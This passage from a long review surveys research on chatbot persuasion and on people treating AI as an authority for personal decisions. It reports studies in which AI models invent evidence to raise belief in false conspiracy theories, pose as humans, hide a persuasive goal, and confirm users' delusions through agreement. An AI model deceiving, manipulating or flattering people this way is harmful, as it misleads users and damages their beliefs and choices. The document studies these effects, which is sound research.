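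The falsehoods were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rand suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model asked for enough facts eventually runs out of good ones. People rarely noticed the falsehoods. In the 2026 study of debaters and canvassers, the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

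In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the conspiracy experiment in both directions, asking 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and having a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, although 91% of the theories were false. The ordinary GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour after the model supported the idea with invented evidence.

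The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed, often arguing against the theory instead as it set out the facts. But even accurate claims raised belief in false theories somewhat, because the model could pick true facts that pointed towards a false conclusion.

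Newer models differed widely. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and lowered belief by 14 points.

These results don't refute the learning view entirely. The participants may have reasoned properly from bad evidence, like a bank clerk who approves a loan on the strength of a well-forged payslip. In that case, good reasoning protects people only if the source is honest. After the experiments, another chatbot told the misled participants what had happened and corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. They may have recognised better evidence, or they may have gone along with whichever chatbot spoke last. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some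 people the accurate arguments first and the false ones second.

### How long the change lasts

Psychologists often take lasting belief change as a sign that people thought about the arguments, because impressions based on superficial cues tend to fade sooner. In several of the experiments, researchers contacted participants again, and News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* gives a follow-up figure for the American voters.

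| Study or report | Subject | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | No significant loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| News Central TV | US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
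| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | UK political issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

The conspiracy result is the exception. The model in that experiment answered the particular reasons each person had given, and a believer who has lost her main reason for a theory may not soon find another, while people who change their minds about immigration keep hearing arguments from both sides. This explanation is speculative, but the political figures suggest that a single conversation usually has little lasting effect. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers also had the AI raise money for Save the Children, and it got people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. When the same people received another £1 four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable.

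Fading doesn't show that the original change was irrational, since people also forget what they learn from teachers and newspapers. The effects of AI persuasion seem to fade much as those of human persuasion do. The teacher's video kept 56% of its effect after five weeks, almost exactly as much as the chatbot. In the 2026 study, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, so it faded at least as much as the AI's.

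### Facts the reader has to take on trust

A person who reads a chatbot's explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle can check it herself by adding 5 cents to $1.05, but she can't work out for herself whether a statement about what investigators found at the site of a plane crash is true. If she finds the statement convincing, she must be assuming that the chatbot didn't make it up. So even when the content of a message persuades people, the effect may depend on their trust in the speaker.

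Suppose a reader thinks a conclusion is 50% likely, and a chatbot then gives her five supporting facts. A chatbot that reports only real facts would find five 80% of the time if the conclusion were true and 2.5% of the time if it were false. A chatbot that invents facts can always produce five. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that this chatbot invents facts, the chance of seeing five is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 if the conclusion is true and 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.1225 if it is false. Her confidence should therefore rise to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1225), or about 87%. If she thinks the chance of invention is 50%, the same five facts should raise her confidence only to about 64%.

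The evidence suggests that trust matters. In both sets of conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. In the later set, this was true whether the model argued for or against the theory. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. But the 2024 experiments reduced belief by an estimated 7 to 14 points even among people with minimal trust in AI. And since the people who talked to debaters or AI models didn't know which they were talking to, their trust may have been no more than people usually give a stranger who seems well informed.

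A large number of claims could persuade people without their weighing each one. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds compelling. People may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Only in this last explanation do people rely on a shortcut, and the data can't rule it out. But if it were the main explanation, the AI's effect would probably have faded faster than the human persuaders' did.

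### Preemption and its critics

Since users have to trust their sources to some extent, philosophers have asked how far this trust should go. Linda Zagzebski defends preemption for human authorities, in which the authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. Lange explains the "track-record" argument for this view, which he also finds in Joseph Raz. The argument is that if an authority is right more often than you are, any compromise between its answers and your own opinion will make you less accurate than simply adopting its answers.

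Suppose the woman is right about 70% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question, the chatbot is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of the questions (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9). If she always adopts the chatbot's answer, she is right 90% of the time. If she sticks to her own answer in half the disagreements, she is right only 80% of the time.

Critics including Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger think an authority's word should count as one piece of evidence, often a weighty one, alongside the person's own. In this example, their view leads to the same answers as preemption but different levels of confidence. Under preemption, she should be 90% confident of every answer, because her own opinion no longer counts. If she counts both opinions, she should be about 95% confident when the chatbot agrees with her and 79% when it disagrees, so she knows which answers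 to look into further.

The two views can lead to different answers when she knows something the chatbot doesn't. She may be right 95% of the time about what she can put up with at work. If she and the chatbot disagree about whether she could stand another year with her manager, there is a 68% chance that she is right. A defender of preemption can fairly reply that the chatbot is not an authority for her on that question, because it isn't better placed than she is to answer it. But she then has to judge which questions this is true of, and to do that she has to keep considering her own reasons.

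The critics have other objections. Lackey worries about people in irrational or corrupt communities, who have little means of discovering that their leaders are wrong if they have let the leaders' word replace their own reasons. Lange reports another objection, from Jäger among others, that people who give up their own reasons lose their grasp of why a belief is true. Lange thinks AI makes both problems worse, because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and may return a verdict without reasons. This description fits a program that reads X-rays better than it fits a chatbot, which can express doubt and readily gives reasons, even if they don't match how it computed its answer.

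### Whether an AI can be an authority

Some philosophers doubt that an AI system can be an authority. According to Lange, Alvin Goldman's view requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to give the reasons for its judgments. Rico Hauswald requires only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, which some AI systems already seem to be. Lange sides with Hauswald because he thinks some AI systems already plainly play the role of an authority, which counts against requiring beliefs. The dispute may not matter much to someone deciding whether to accept an answer, since a source that is right nine times in ten is worth listening to whether or not it has beliefs.

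*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that people rely on calculators, maps and clocks without usually treating them as authorities in the way they treat a doctor. The paper argues that a chatbot's humanlike language leads users to credit it with superior understanding, and to rely on its text instead of verifying the facts. If this is right, a good record can't fully explain why people defer to chatbots, since a calculator's nearly perfect record at arithmetic doesn't usually lead people to treat it as an authority.

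### Whether a good record carries over

The track-record argument works only if the record covers the same kind of question. The woman's chatbot had a record with spreadsheets and emails. She could reasonably take this as some evidence of good judgment elsewhere, as she might with a colleague who was good at her job. But a colleague who gives bad career advice may later hear about it from the people who took it. The woman never sees how the chatbot's advice to other people turned out, so she has no record of that advice to judge it by.

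Part of her question is also about what she values. In the political experiments, chatbots changed people's minds on some questions of this kind, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. They seem to have done so largely by supplying facts, which can legitimately change someone's view of a policy even if their values stay the same. The woman's chatbot could similarly tell her what freelancers in her trade earn. But if it told her that independence is worth a drop in income, it could not support that claim with a fact, and its record of getting facts right would give her little reason to agree.

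The persuasion experiments also differ from her conversation in that the researchers chose the conclusion and the participants hadn't asked for it. Chen and colleagues think the hardest part of political persuasion by chatbot is getting voters to talk to one. A person who asks a chatbot whether to resign is already talking to it. She may also need far fewer than 37 claims to be convinced, since she came for an answer.

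Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder for it to persuade, by about 4 points for each standard deviation of use. If trust came mainly from a good record, we would expect the opposite. The researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News that people who know more about how AI models work also seem less susceptible to them. But frequent users may have seen more of AI's mistakes, in which case their caution also comes from its record.

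## How often people ask chatbots to judge and decide for them

All four accounts depend partly on how common oracular authority is. An explanation that appeals to reverence looks stronger if millions of people ask chatbots to run their lives than if a few hundred do. Chat logs rarely show whether users accept the answers, so researchers have counted requests instead. They would count the woman with the letter of resignation as soon as she asked whether to quit, even if she then disagreed with the answer.

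### Four pairs of requests

Cheng and colleagues sort personal questions by what the user is trying to do. For each of four tasks, they pair an oracle request with one that leaves the answer to the user. They name each kind of request after the role it gives the chatbot.

| Task | Oracle request | Other request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | *Interpreter*: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | *Contextualizer*: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
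| Judging what is right | *Evaluator*: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | *Deliberator*: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | *Decision-maker*: "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | *Strategist*: "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
| Expressing oneself | *Ghost-writer*: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | *Editor*: "Can you make my email more concise" |

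The first two tasks concern the user's beliefs, and the last two concern her actions. Ghost-writing counts only when the text is personal, such as a love letter, so business emails and short stories don't qualify. The researchers also leave out people who only describe their feelings, because no one can tell from the text alone whether they want a verdict. In borderline cases, the researchers choose the milder reading. For example, they treat someone who asks for "a good place to start" as wanting options.

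The columns differ partly because of how people phrase their questions. People who wonder whether a text message sounds upset tend to ask exactly that, whether they're asking a friend or a chatbot, and few would think to ask for a list of possible interpretations. Someone who types "Was my manager unfair?" may want a ruling or another opinion before making up her mind, but the question counts as an oracle request either way.

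Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to a ninth category for everything else, such as coding and factual questions. Two expert annotators independently labelled 219 of the messages. The model's labels matched one annotator's on 72% of these messages and the other's on 74%, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. After correcting for chance, the annotators' labels matched each other about as closely as they matched the model's.

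The model did worst on the Interpreter role. Of 30 messages it labeled Interpreter, one annotator agreed with the label on 9 and the other on 14. Some of the rest were other types of oracle request. For example, both annotators read "Do you think our relationship will be better" as asking for an evaluation. One annotator thought 12 of the 30 were not oracle requests at all, and the other thought 9 were not.

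### Personal questions in public chat logs

The researchers applied these labels to two public collections. One was WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from which they kept about 60,000 English messages with some personal content. The other, ThoughtTrace, contains 8,526 messages that 1,058 people sent to various models in 2026. Personal questions of the eight types made up 18% of the WildChat messages and 38% of those in ThoughtTrace. The 18% is a poor estimate for ChatGPT use in general, because the researchers first discarded messages with nothing personal in them.

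In both WildChat and ThoughtTrace, more than 90% of personal questions about beliefs were oracle requests. Questions about actions were more evenly split. Among people choosing what to do, 44% in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace asked for a decision, and the rest asked for options. For personal writing, 56% in WildChat and 52% in ThoughtTrace asked the chatbot to write the text.

Phrasing may explain much of the contrast between beliefs and actions. People commonly ask "What could I do this evening?" but rarely "What are several possible explanations of my procrastination?", so most people who want to understand themselves will make an oracle request, whatever they plan to do with the answer.

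The overall share of oracle requests in WildChat did not change significantly over the 14 months, though one would expect it to grow if people were handing over more and more of their judgment. Among personal questions, requests for interpretation and evaluation became more common, and requests for options became less common. As a share of all messages, only interpretation grew significantly, and it is the role the model labels least reliably. When the two writing roles are left out, however, oracle requests among personal questions do rise significantly. The trend therefore depends on what one counts, and WildChat also over-represents heavy users.

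In ThoughtTrace, the rate of oracle requests was higher among men than women, among people aged 34 or under than older people, and among weekly users than occasional ones.

### Four years of donated chats

People who know that researchers will read their chats may leave out the personal ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a tool that labels a person's past conversations with ChatGPT or Claude and lets them share only the labels. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations, and 52 of those completed the study. Their histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, including 30,645 personal questions.

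The researchers compared each person only with herself over time and found that the odds of a personal question being an oracle request grew by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of someone's personal questions were oracle requests at the start, the odds would be 1. After a year they would be 1.4, which means 58% of her personal questions would be oracle requests. After three years, the share would be 73%.

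As a share of all messages, though, oracle requests stayed flat. Both results can be true if the other type of personal question became rarer. Suppose someone used to send 12 oracle requests and 12 requests for options or edits in every 100 messages, and now sends 12 and 8. Oracle requests have risen from 50% to 60% of her personal questions but are still 12% of all her messages.

A decline in ghost-writing also helped keep the share flat. The odds that a personal question was a request for ghost-writing roughly halved each year, and without the writing roles, oracle requests grew as a share of all messages. The number of messages each person sent doubled every year, and the number of oracle requests grew 2.27-fold. A typical donor therefore asks for verdicts far more often than she did three years ago, mainly because she uses chatbots far more overall.

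These figures come from a small group of people who already used chatbots for personal matters, and the first three months contain only 82 messages from three donors. The models also changed over the period. People might ask for advice more often because the advice got better, even if they defer to the chatbot no more than before.

### What people think they ask for

Before using the tool, the 52 donors ranked the roles in which they had used AI over the previous six months. Only 12 correctly named the role they had used most. If they had guessed at random among the eight roles, six or seven would have been right.

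Donors mostly erred by underestimating how often they used chatbots in oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. As a group, donors ranked the Deliberator role second and the Decision-maker role third, but in their messages Decision-maker came first and Deliberator came second to last.

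The survey's wording may explain part of this. It described the Deliberator role as using AI to "help me get more information to make a judgment." Someone who looks up the usual notice period before deciding whether to resign could reasonably choose that role. The labelling model would classify her question as factual and put it in the ninth category. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the roles differently from how the model applied them.

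Afterwards, 51 of the 52 accepted the tool's analysis as accurate. They saw examples from their own chats, but the average donor had sent about 2,700 messages and could hardly reread them all. They mostly had to trust the AI's verdict about them, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the labels were right.

About two thirds of the donors were surprised by their results, and 19 said they intended to make fewer oracle requests. The researchers did not check whether those donors then made fewer. One donor explained, "I doubt myself a LOT". Another said they tend to ask the AI to decide when they are under stress, and go back to working things out for themselves when life returns to normal. Weber thought people turn to charismatic leaders in times of distress, but a person under stress may also just lack the energy to deliberate.

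The donors' stated reasons for taking personal questions to AI fit the second explanation better. The most common reason, which 81% chose, was that AI is available when they need it, while 65% said it is faster or easier than asking a person and 58% said it feels less judgmental. A user could have all three reasons without thinking the chatbot knows best.

### Asking an AI and asking a "human"

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people ask for more verdicts when they think they are talking to an AI. They recruited 520 Americans to discuss a decision they hadn't yet made, such as whether to ask for a raise or get back in touch with someone. About half knew they were talking to an AI model (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers told the others that they were talking to another participant, but their partner was one of the same three models.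 It had instructions to pose as a human, and its replies were delayed to make this more convincing. Even so, 68 of the 254 people in this group found it somewhat or very hard to believe that their partner was another participant.

Oracle requests made up 20.0% of participants' messages when the partner was labeled "AI" and 11.1% when it was labeled "human". The difference remained significant when the researchers excluded the 68 doubters. About 65% of participants in the "AI" group and 51% in the "human" group made at least one oracle request.

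The groups differed in more than the label, however. The models had to behave like a person in one group and like an assistant in the other, and people respond to how a partner writes. Suppose a participant mentions a difficult manager. The assistant might reply with a plan for asking for a raise, and she would naturally ask what to say first. The "human" might reply with a story about its own manager, and she would more naturally sympathise. She could therefore make more oracle requests to the assistant even if she didn't know which partner was an AI.

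To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at each participant's second message, sent after a single reply from the partner. The difference remained (16.9% against 7.9%), but one reply may be enough to set the tone of a conversation. To isolate the label's effect, they would need to give both groups replies written in the same way.

The experiment also shows that how often people ask for verdicts is a poor guide to how much their views change. Participants asked the labelled AI for nearly twice as many verdicts as they asked the "human". They reported which way they were leaning before and after the conversation, and the average shift was almost the same, at 1.03 points with the AI and 1.06 with the "human". They also rated the two partners as about equally trustworthy.

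Within the whole sample, people who made at least one oracle request shifted more than those who made none (1.16 points against 0.89). This doesn't show that the answers to those requests caused the larger shift, because people who are still unsure are probably more likely both to ask for a decision and to change their minds.

Participants who knew they were talking to an AI had supplied a metaphor for AI beforehand. Each standard deviation of warmth in these metaphors was associated with 55% higher odds of making an oracle request. One might expect the opposite from Boyer's theory, since a caring adviser seems less detached than a cold one. The result fits the charismatic view somewhat better, although people can like a chatbot enough to ask for its opinion without thinking it extraordinary.

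### Whole conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They rated whole conversations rather than single messages, which can't show whether someone relies on a chatbot all day or asked it one idle question. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

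They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for these things to happen:

- *reality distortion potential*, when the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion;
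- *value judgment distortion potential*, when the user hands moral judgments to the AI;
- *action distortion potential*, when she hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, such as what to write to a partner.

The last two come closest to oracle requests. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each type as absent, mild, moderate or severe. In a test on 50 conversations, its ratings matched a human rater's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

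Severe reality distortion potential was rare, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot every day, that comes to 76,000 a day. Severe cases of the other two types were less common, but each type still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Cases were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

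These rates are much lower than those of Cheng and colleagues, but the two studies count different things. Cheng and colleagues count a single question about whether to resign as an oracle request. Sharma and colleagues rate action distortion potential as severe only when a user hands over many decisions in several parts of her life, perhaps from setting boundaries at work to eating fast food. They might rate the conversation about resigning as moderate, because one very confident answer on a weighty matter can qualify if the user doesn't push back.

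The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had acted in a way they felt was unlike them. Typically, they had sent a message the AI drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to tell it.

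Even these cases are weak evidence that the chatbot changed users' beliefs. Nobody measured what the users believed beforehand, and the most common source of reality distortion potential was the AI's agreement with beliefs they already held. A man who writes "this makes so much sense" after Claude agrees that his colleagues are spying on him may have already been nearly certain of it.

### Users who call the AI "Master"

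Sharma and colleagues also measured authority projection, in which users explicitly place the AI above themselves. Their definition excludes politeness, repeated requests for help, and prompts such as "you are an expert lawyer". Someone who asks twenty times whether to quit her job but never says that the chatbot knows better than she does would not count. The measure can therefore miss people who obey a chatbot without comment and include people who praise it extravagantly but then do as they like.

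In severe cases, users called the AI "Master", "goddess" or "Daddy", described themselves as its servant or child, and asked its permission to do things like go to sleep. The researchers sorted 539 conversations, roughly one in 2,800 of the whole sample, by the role the user gave the AI. The most common role was expert or mentor, followed by owner or master, then divine figure, then parent or partner.

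Some of the "Master" conversations were creative role-play or pet-play, according to the researchers' summary. The summary also mentions 15 to 20 cases where comments such as "Problem solved, my master" appeared in computer code or in the AI's own replies. In the second most common role overall, the user made the AI call him "Master" or act as his servant, the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. Some of the titles users gave the AI may also show less deference than they seem to. "Sensei" and "Maestro", for example, are ordinary ways to address a teacher in Japanese and Spanish.

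Role-play probably doesn't account for all of it. According to the same summary, users deferred to the AI on their relationships and finances, which would be unusual subjects for role-play. Signs of actual harm, such as regret, were also more common where authority projection was stronger, which would be surprising if everyone were pretending. But this pattern includes users who treated the AI as a mentor as well as those who treated it as a master, and there were few harmful cases. Someone can also role-play obedience and sincerely defer at the same time. The researchers note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they cede authority, and such deference need not harm them.

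Sharma and colleagues don't estimate how many of the "Master" conversations were role-play, so we can't tell from them how many people revere a chatbot. Even if all 539 were sincere, open submission would be very rare. Supporters of the charismatic view could reply that followers don't have to announce that they recognize a leader, and Weber did not require it. But these supporters would then need another way to tell a devoted user from one who just finds the chatbot useful.

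### Thumbs up for being told what to do

Claude's users can rate its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three types. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they regretted what they had done.

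People who like a verdict do not necessarily believe it. A user may be grateful for a well-written message to her ex, or may just enjoy hearing that she was right. The researchers also don't know how the same users would have rated a reply that let them answer the question themselves.

In this set, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might reflect a change in who leaves ratings. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will rate a conversation because the code didn't run, so personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

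### Religious belief and moral advice

In 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned against relying on AI as an oracle. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, found that more religious Americans reported asking AI chatbots for moral advice more often. The researchers surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and another 347 that September, using a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). How often people asked correlated with how religious they considered themselves, at 0.21 and 0.27. The correlations with how often they prayed and attended services were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

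The researchers then looked for traits that might explain the link. One was perceived authority, which they measured by how far people agreed that chatbots are "trusted authorities" for moral advice. Another was a general habit of seeking moral advice, which they measured with 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. When they tested each trait separately, perceived authority accounted for 38% of the link with religious practice in the first survey and 32% in the second, while the general habit accounted for 81% and 66%.

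These shares overlap because people who seek advice from many sources also tend to see AI as more of an authority, so the researchers put the traits into a single model. In the first survey, each extra point of religious practice went with 0.316 extra points of asking AI. Perceived authority accounted for 0.067 of this, or about 21%. In the second survey, it accounted for 0.081 out of 0.357, or about 23%. The general habit of seeking advice from many sources accounted for more, at 72% and 45%. General respect for authority, measured only in the second survey, explained nothing further.

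So perceived authority explains about a fifth of why religious people ask AI for moral advice more often. It better explains who asks in general. In the second survey's combined model, seeing AI as more of an authority was about as strongly associated with asking it more often as the general habit was (standardised coefficients of 0.43 and 0.41). In the first survey, its association was clearly weaker than the habit's (0.25 against 0.60).

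Each survey questioned people only once, so the influence could run the other way. People may come to see a chatbot as an authority because they have asked it often and liked the answers. The link from religion through perceived authority is also uncertain, because in the second survey religious practice no longer significantly predicted perceived authority once the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. The answers are also self-reported, and the 52 donors' mistakes give some reason to doubt them.

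Zheng and colleagues don't claim that people follow the moral advice they ask for. Their main finding is that the people who ask AI most often also tend to ask many others, which suggests that many people don't simply defer to AI. Someone who asks her sister, an old friend and ChatGPT the same question may not treat any one answer as final.

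## Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

Suppose the woman with the letter of resignation had received exactly the same reply from a stranger on an internet forum. It should have persuaded her about as much if she accepted the chatbot's advice for the reasons it gave, but less if she accepted it because it came from a chatbot.

Studies that use real advisers can't isolate the effect of the speaker being an AI, because changing the speaker also changes the words. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. But human advisers in such studies often write much less than the AI. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the humans averaged about 65 words per conversation and the AI averaged 525.

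### One text, three labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the arguments moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). The shift with the AI label differed from the shift with no label by 0.11 points.

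Most people believed the labels (94.6% of those told it was an AI and 89.3% of those told it was a human). When the researchers left out those who didn't believe the label, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance.

The experiment was too small to rule out a slight penalty for AI. The planned sample of 1,500 participants gave an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference would have required about nine times as many people, because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. A bonus for AI fits the data less well. The upper end of the confidence interval is 0.80 points, so any advantage over a human expert was probably less than a tenth of the total shift.

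### An AI that passes for a human

Whether the speaker is an AI might matter more in a conversation than in a single message. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude argued about college costs for undocumented students, introducing itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human. The estimated difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.018 points five weeks later. The chatbot's total effect was 0.363 points at first, and the margin of error on the difference was about 0.065, so the introduction could still have changed the effect by up to roughly a sixth.

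*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people talked to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. The researchers described the model to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and belief in the other claims fell by about 5. Neither the description nor giving the model a more human tone made a significant difference.

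The word "expert" only implied a human. In comments at the end, 45% of this group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. Convincing people that their partner is human is hard even when it's true. Maier and colleagues used no deception, but only 64% of participants who had chatted with a real person believed they had.

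Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a different result with 554 people from the US and UK, recruited for their negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less judged by a machine.

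Part of this gap may come from how the study selected participants. It excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. It did not screen the AI-label group in a similar way, so only the human-label group lost its most suspicious members. If the 87 had stayed in and changed their beliefs as much as the AI-label group did, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 6. If they had not changed their beliefs at all, it would have been under 2.

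Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because health matters more to people personally than topics like the Kennedy assassination, and because people may have become warier of chatbots. Participants who saw their partner as more neutral changed their beliefs more, which fits Boyer's idea that people listen to sources without a stake. But participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, which contradicts the assumption that a machine will seem more detached than a person. Participants gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called their partner neutral because it had convinced them.

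### Verdicts without arguments

The messages in these experiments were full of reasons, so the label may have had little additional effect. People who see only a verdict have little besides its source to judge it by.

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether people respond differently to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. They asked 52 people to spot which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After choosing, participants saw the choice of either "another participant" or a "computer algorithm" and could change their own. The two advisers were equally accurate. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched about 30% of the time, and the odds of switching were roughly four times as high when the adviser was the algorithm. People also preferred the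 algorithm in the experiment where they guessed a man's weight from a photograph.

In both cases, the human was another member of the public. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) instead compared AI with an expert. In this study, 273 people estimated teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. For some matches, they saw a forecast labelled as an expert's or an AI's, deliberately set slightly too high or too low. The high and low forecasts were about 15 percentage points apart on average, and participants' own estimates differed by 4.75 points, about a third as much. The AI label increased this effect by 1.32 points, which was not statistically significant. Similarly, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and others, whose data it includes, people updated their beliefs about equally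 on identical advice labelled as human or AI.

Colombatto and Fleming think the algorithm's advantage comes from what people expect it to be good at. In another of their experiments, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of the images right and another get 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still judged the first to be more confident in its choices. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, participants did not judge the algorithm to be more confident than a person overall. Both experiments measured how confident the adviser seemed, not whether people followed its advice. Still, if the advantage depends on expected skill, the label "AI" should influence people less when they ask whether to leave a job than when they ask a question of fact, unless they think chatbots are good at careers advice.

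### Advice about health, money and morals

People tend to prefer a human source when they rate personal advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional patient asked, for example, whether chest discomfort called for a trip to the emergency room. Participants found the same advice more credible when it came from a human nurse than from an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much, and sometimes more. Participants who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than others did.

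The pattern is similar for financial advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher in quality when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label.

Advice that people rate more highly doesn't necessarily change more minds. In Wunderlich and colleagues' study of Olympic forecasts, 29% of participants said afterward that the expert had helped them most and only 17% named the AI, although the AI had changed their forecasts at least as much. They had also felt slightly more confident after seeing an AI forecast. But some studies do find that the AI label reduces persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong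 arguments partly made up for this. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper by Goel and others in which AI-written corrections of false claims worked better when they were attributed to a human expert.

There is less evidence on moral advice, and it is mixed. Maier and colleagues cite one experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a human. In another, which used economic games, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it.

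### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling users this makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the experiment, 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and also the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its goal.

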